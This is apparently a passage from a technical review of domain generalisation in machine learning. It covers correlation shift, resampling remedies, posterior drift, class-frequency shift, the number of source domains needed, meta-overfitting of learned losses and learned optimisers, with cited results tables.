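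*OoD-Bench* (2021) measured diversity shift and correlation shift in existing datasets and found that one of the two dominates in most of them. Most algorithms did not do equally well on both groups of datasets. Researchers have usually tested learned losses on datasets such as PACS and Rotated MNIST, where diversity shift dominates, so good results there are weak evidence about correlation shift.

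Holding out a domain simulates diversity shift almost automatically, because domains such as cartoons, photographs and paintings look different from one another. It simulates correlation shift only if the shortcut predicts the label less accurately than the intended features do in some source domain. Colored MNIST would need a third source domain in which colour agreed with the label less than 75% of the time.

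#### Breaking the correlation by resampling

A more direct remedy is to remove the correlation from the training data. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* on text from two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. They selected training data so that about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of the texts from the other had a positive label, then reversed these proportions in the shifted test set. A classifier that learns to predict the label from each source's writing style does badly on this test set.

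They ran 16 random searches over settings for each method and dataset, then repeated the best setting with five random seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the group of texts with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Fish | 84 | 36 | 48 | 56 |
| CORAL | 85 | 40 | 49 | 58 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
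| LISA | 87 | 42 | 56 | 62 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

Downsampling discards texts until the source no longer predicts the label. If one source has 100 positive and 400 negative texts and the other has the reverse, downsampling keeps 100 texts with each label from each source, or 400 of the 1,000. Upsampling instead repeats texts from the rarer source-label combinations. LISA, which blends selected pairs of examples, also uses balanced sampling.

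Resampling beat ERM by seven or eight points on average, while CORAL, IRM and Fish stayed within two points of ERM. Resampling is only a partial remedy, though, because the worst group in the mortality test was still below 50%. Choosing a better checkpoint did not replace resampling. Tan and colleagues followed ERM throughout training and found that its accuracy on shifted data never came close to its accuracy on data like the training set.

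They did not test a learned loss, but resampling could also improve the meta-loss. If a method selected held-out digits so that colour agreed with the label half the time, shape would predict the label 75% of the time and colour only 50%. However, this requires knowing the shortcut in advance, and anyone who knows it could balance the training data directly. Simulated shift is most attractive when nobody knows which features are misleading, and then neither the held-out data nor the training data can be resampled in this way.

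### When the right label depends on the domain

In Colored MNIST, a classifier based on shape does reasonably well in every domain, but in some problems no single classifier does. For example, two groups of people may disagree about whether the same comment is offensive. If each group is a domain, any fixed answer is wrong for one of them. This is posterior drift, in which $p(y\mid x)$ changes so much between domains that the best classifier changes too.

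Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, work out how much a classifier loses by ignoring the domain. They compare the lowest possible error of a classifier that receives only the input $x$, written $R_{\mathrm{pool}}$, with that of a classifier that also receives some information $m$ about the domain, written $R_{\mathrm{DI}}$. The information could be an annotator's age or a sample of unlabelled inputs. Under posterior drift they prove that

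$$R_{\mathrm{pool}}-R_{\mathrm{DI}}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best labels given $x$ and $m$, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that two random draws of $m$ for the same input lead to different best labels. Pooled ERM is therefore provably suboptimal whenever both are above zero, however much data it is trained on.

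For example, suppose two equally large groups take opposite views of 30% of comments, and each person follows the group's view 90% of the time. On the disputed comments, the pooled labels split evenly, so a classifier without the group as an input is wrong half the time, compared with 10% for a classifier that has it. Over all comments, including the group lowers the error rate by $0.3\times0.4$, or 12 percentage points. The theorem guarantees half of this reduction, because $\gamma=0.8$ and $\epsilon=0.15$.

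If one classifier is optimal in every domain, the gap is zero and domain information cannot lower the best possible error. Zhu and colleagues think this describes the usual image benchmarks and helps explain why ERM is so hard to beat on them. A small network can still benefit from domain information, because an easier function may be enough with the extra input.

Their experiments add the domain information to the network's input and otherwise train with ordinary ERM.

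| Test | Domain information | Pooled ERM | Informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, many annotators | Age, region and similar facts | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| Product reviews, unseen reviewers | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| PACS, small DINOv2 | Short description of the style | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| PACS, large DINOv2 | Short description of the style | 96.1 | 96.3 |

The gain on PACS nearly disappears with the larger network, which fits the theory. With the large CLIP network it disappears completely, and both methods score 98.6%. The gain on reviews is about as large as the uncertainty in the pooled score.

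The 41-point gain on sentiment is questionable. To produce it, age and region would have to explain almost all the disagreement between annotators, and a combination of such facts may come close to identifying an individual. D3G, an earlier method that also uses domain information, reached only 54.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that D3G does worse because it trains a separate output layer for each domain, which works poorly with many domains and few labels in each.

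A learned auxiliary loss affects which classifier training finds, but that classifier still receives only $x$, so by these results its error cannot fall below $R_{\mathrm{pool}}$. A lower error requires giving the classifier information about the target, as ARM's context network does.

Colored MNIST shows both the promise and the limit of this remedy. A classifier that knew the colours were reversed could invert them and reach 90% accuracy, better than any classifier based on shape. Unlabelled images are enough to detect the reversal, because colour and shape indicate the same class in about 30% of the target images, compared with 70% and 65% in the two source domains. But a network trained only on the source domains has had no chance to learn that 30% agreement means the colours are reversed. The theory of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the target is drawn at random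 from the same population of domains as the sources.

### When class frequencies change too

Class frequencies can change along with the appearance of each class. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, separate the two effects. For a held-out domain $i$, they bound its error $R_i$ by the error on the other sources, $R_{-i}$, plus two terms:

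$$R_i\le R_{-i}+\sum_c\lvert\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)\rvert\,R_{-i,c}+L\sum_c\pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c})$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the frequency of class $c$, and $R_{-i,c}$ is the error on that class in the other sources. $W_1$ measures how far the features of class $c$ must move to turn one distribution into the other, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change as the features move. A change in class frequencies therefore increases the error most when it makes a poorly recognised class more common.

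RC-Align trains on episodes like MLDG's, with a hand-designed alignment loss that pulls each image's features towards the average for the same class in other domains. It also blends the features of different images (manifold mixup). It uses the held-out domain to update the network, not to learn the loss. The table gives accuracy on VLCS as each part is added.

| Training | Average | Worst domain |
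|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 64.3 |
| MLDG | 77.2 | 65.2 |
| ERM with alignment loss | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Simulated shift with alignment loss | 80.2 | 67.4 |
| RC-Align, including mixup | 81.0 | 68.5 |

The alignment loss provides 2.1 points of the average 3.5-point gain over ERM, and simulated shift adds 0.6. The same pattern appears on five datasets where some classes are rare and class frequencies differ between domains. On average, ERM scores 77.6% on these datasets, MLDG 77.8% and RC-Align 81.7%. Simulated shift alone hardly helps, even though it could have simulated the datasets' changes in class frequency.

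Yeom and colleagues also give a proof that the alignment loss controls the last term of their bound, but it provides little support for that claim. The proof's upper limit includes the diameter of the feature space, which $W_1$ can never exceed, so the inequality holds whatever the value of the alignment loss. Their measurements are better evidence. On VLCS, the alignment loss on the target had a 0.69 correlation with the difference between target and source error.

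Their results on four ordinary DomainBed datasets also include MetaReg, which learns a penalty on the classifier's weights and which the benchmark studies had left out. MetaReg averaged 69.0%, against 68.9% for ERM and 69.2% for MLDG. It beat ERM by two points on TerraIncognita but trailed it by two on PACS, so the learned penalty made almost no difference on average.

### How many source domains are enough?

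Even a method designed to find stable features needs enough source domains to distinguish them from unstable ones. Suppose an image classifier could use two shortcuts, colour and background. The average strength of the evidence for the correct class is 1 from colour and 2 from background in one source domain, and 2 and 1 in another. Each shortcut varies between the domains, but their sum is 3 in both, so a feature that adds them appears stable. If both shortcuts reverse in the target domain, the sum reverses too.

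A third source domain with strengths of 1 and 1 would reveal the problem, because the strengths sum to 2 there. No other weighted combination of the two shortcuts has the same non-zero strength in all three domains. In general, a linear method needs more source domains than there are independent shortcuts to rule out.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a condition of this kind for IRM in a model with linear features. They showed that with nonlinear features, IRM can fail badly unless the test data are similar to the training data. Zhu and colleagues quote the paper's conclusion that IRM and its alternatives "fundamentally do not improve over standard ERM".

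Each PACS test has three source domains, which in the linear model are enough to rule out only two shortcuts, while ResNet-18 produces 512 features. Running thousands of simulated-shift episodes does not remove this limit, because there are only three ways to hold out one of three domains. Learned augmentation such as AugLearn creates more varied images, but the feedback on them still comes from the same held-out domains.

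More domains help only if they are relevant to the target. Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) studied this in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, using 243 tasks in which a network must detect a weak seismic signal in five seconds of noise. They simulated the signals using every combination of five settings with three levels each ($3^5=243$). The 102 test tasks came from a separate cluster of similar tasks, and another 35 tasks used real earthquake recordings.

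One study trained Reptile and FOMAML, two methods similar to MAML that need less compute, with two ways of choosing training tasks. Uniform sampling gave every task the same chance, while diverse sampling favoured unusual tasks so that near-duplicates did not dominate. Diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks because the training tasks it favoured were less similar to them, but it raised accuracy on the real recordings, which those training tasks resembled more closely.

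Similarity to the test tasks therefore mattered more than variety among the training tasks. Myren and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed, so the study doesn't show how many are enough. Their networks also trained on a few labelled examples from each test task, which domain generalisation does not allow.

For a learned loss, the natural remedy is to give more weight to the held-out domains that most resemble the expected target. If the target is a hospital with old scanners, holding out the source hospital with the oldest scanner is a better test than holding out one at random. This requires some knowledge of the target, but much less than a labelled dataset would provide.

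### Overfitting the held-out domains

Another risk is meta-overfitting. If cartoons in PACS have clean outlines and flat backgrounds, a flexible feature critic can learn to favour features that suit only those cartoons. The meta-loss then falls without improving performance on sketches. Even a small averaged critic has tens of thousands of weights, and PACS provides only three held-out domains to fit them on.

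The obvious remedy for overfitting is a loss function with fewer parameters. Gao chose a polynomial for ITL because a weighted combination of existing losses seemed too rigid and a neural network too flexible. Gao then chose a fourth-order polynomial after comparing orders two to five on the rotated digits used to learn the loss. Choosing the order this way could also overfit to those digits, but ITL's gains on unrelated image datasets suggest that any overfitting was not severe.

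Even a loss with few parameters can pass a lot of information about the held-out domains to the network if the loss and the network change together. Suppose a loss has a single parameter, which selects one feature to penalise. Once that parameter is fixed, the loss can penalise only one feature. But if the parameter changes at every step of a long run, each of the network's 512 features can receive a different total penalty, and the network can then carry far more information about the held-out domains than one parameter could hold.

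Vicol and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022). They distinguished warm starts, which continue training the same network after each outer update, from cold starts, which train a new network each time. With warm starts, the network could absorb a surprising amount of information about the outer objective even when there were few outer parameters.

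Feature-Critic uses a warm start, and ITL uses cold starts, which prevent this leak but take far more computation. A check that needs less computation is to keep one source domain out of both network training and loss updates, and to stop learning the loss when accuracy on that domain falls. But with three source domains, this leaves only two for the episodes.

### An analogy with learned optimisers

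Learned optimisation methods are analogous to learned losses because both are trained by solving an outer problem. The optimisation methods search for the minimum of a function, and their designers train them on a collection of example functions. Results on other kinds of function show how these methods behave outside their training distribution, but they do not measure how well learned losses work, because the shift is between kinds of function instead of kinds of image.

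*Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers* (van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa, 2026) reports that Ma and colleagues tested several learned methods on functions unlike those used in training, and that these methods failed while classical algorithms remained reliable. Another learned method, which selected an optimiser for each run, did not transfer from one standard collection of functions to another. Its designers attributed this to the low similarity between the two collections.

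Van der Schelling and colleagues limited the risk by letting their method choose only among four established optimisers, since a bad choice does less harm when every option is a sound algorithm. On one unfamiliar collection, the method beat all four. On two others, it did no better than switching between the optimisers at random, but it stayed close to the best single optimiser.

*Learning to Evolve for Optimization via Stability-Inducing Neural Unrolling* (2025) reports a clearer success. Its optimiser was trained only on synthetic functions, then planned drone paths on 56 problems without further training. It beat the runner-up by 3.4% to 14.2% in all seven terrain groups. The paper attributes this to limits on how far each proposed solution can move.

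The counterpart for a learned loss would be a combination of established losses with learned weights. Gao tested one such loss, a version of symmetric cross-entropy, on PACS, and it scored below ITL. That test involved new picture styles, so it does not show whether the more restricted loss would be safer when a correlation reverses.
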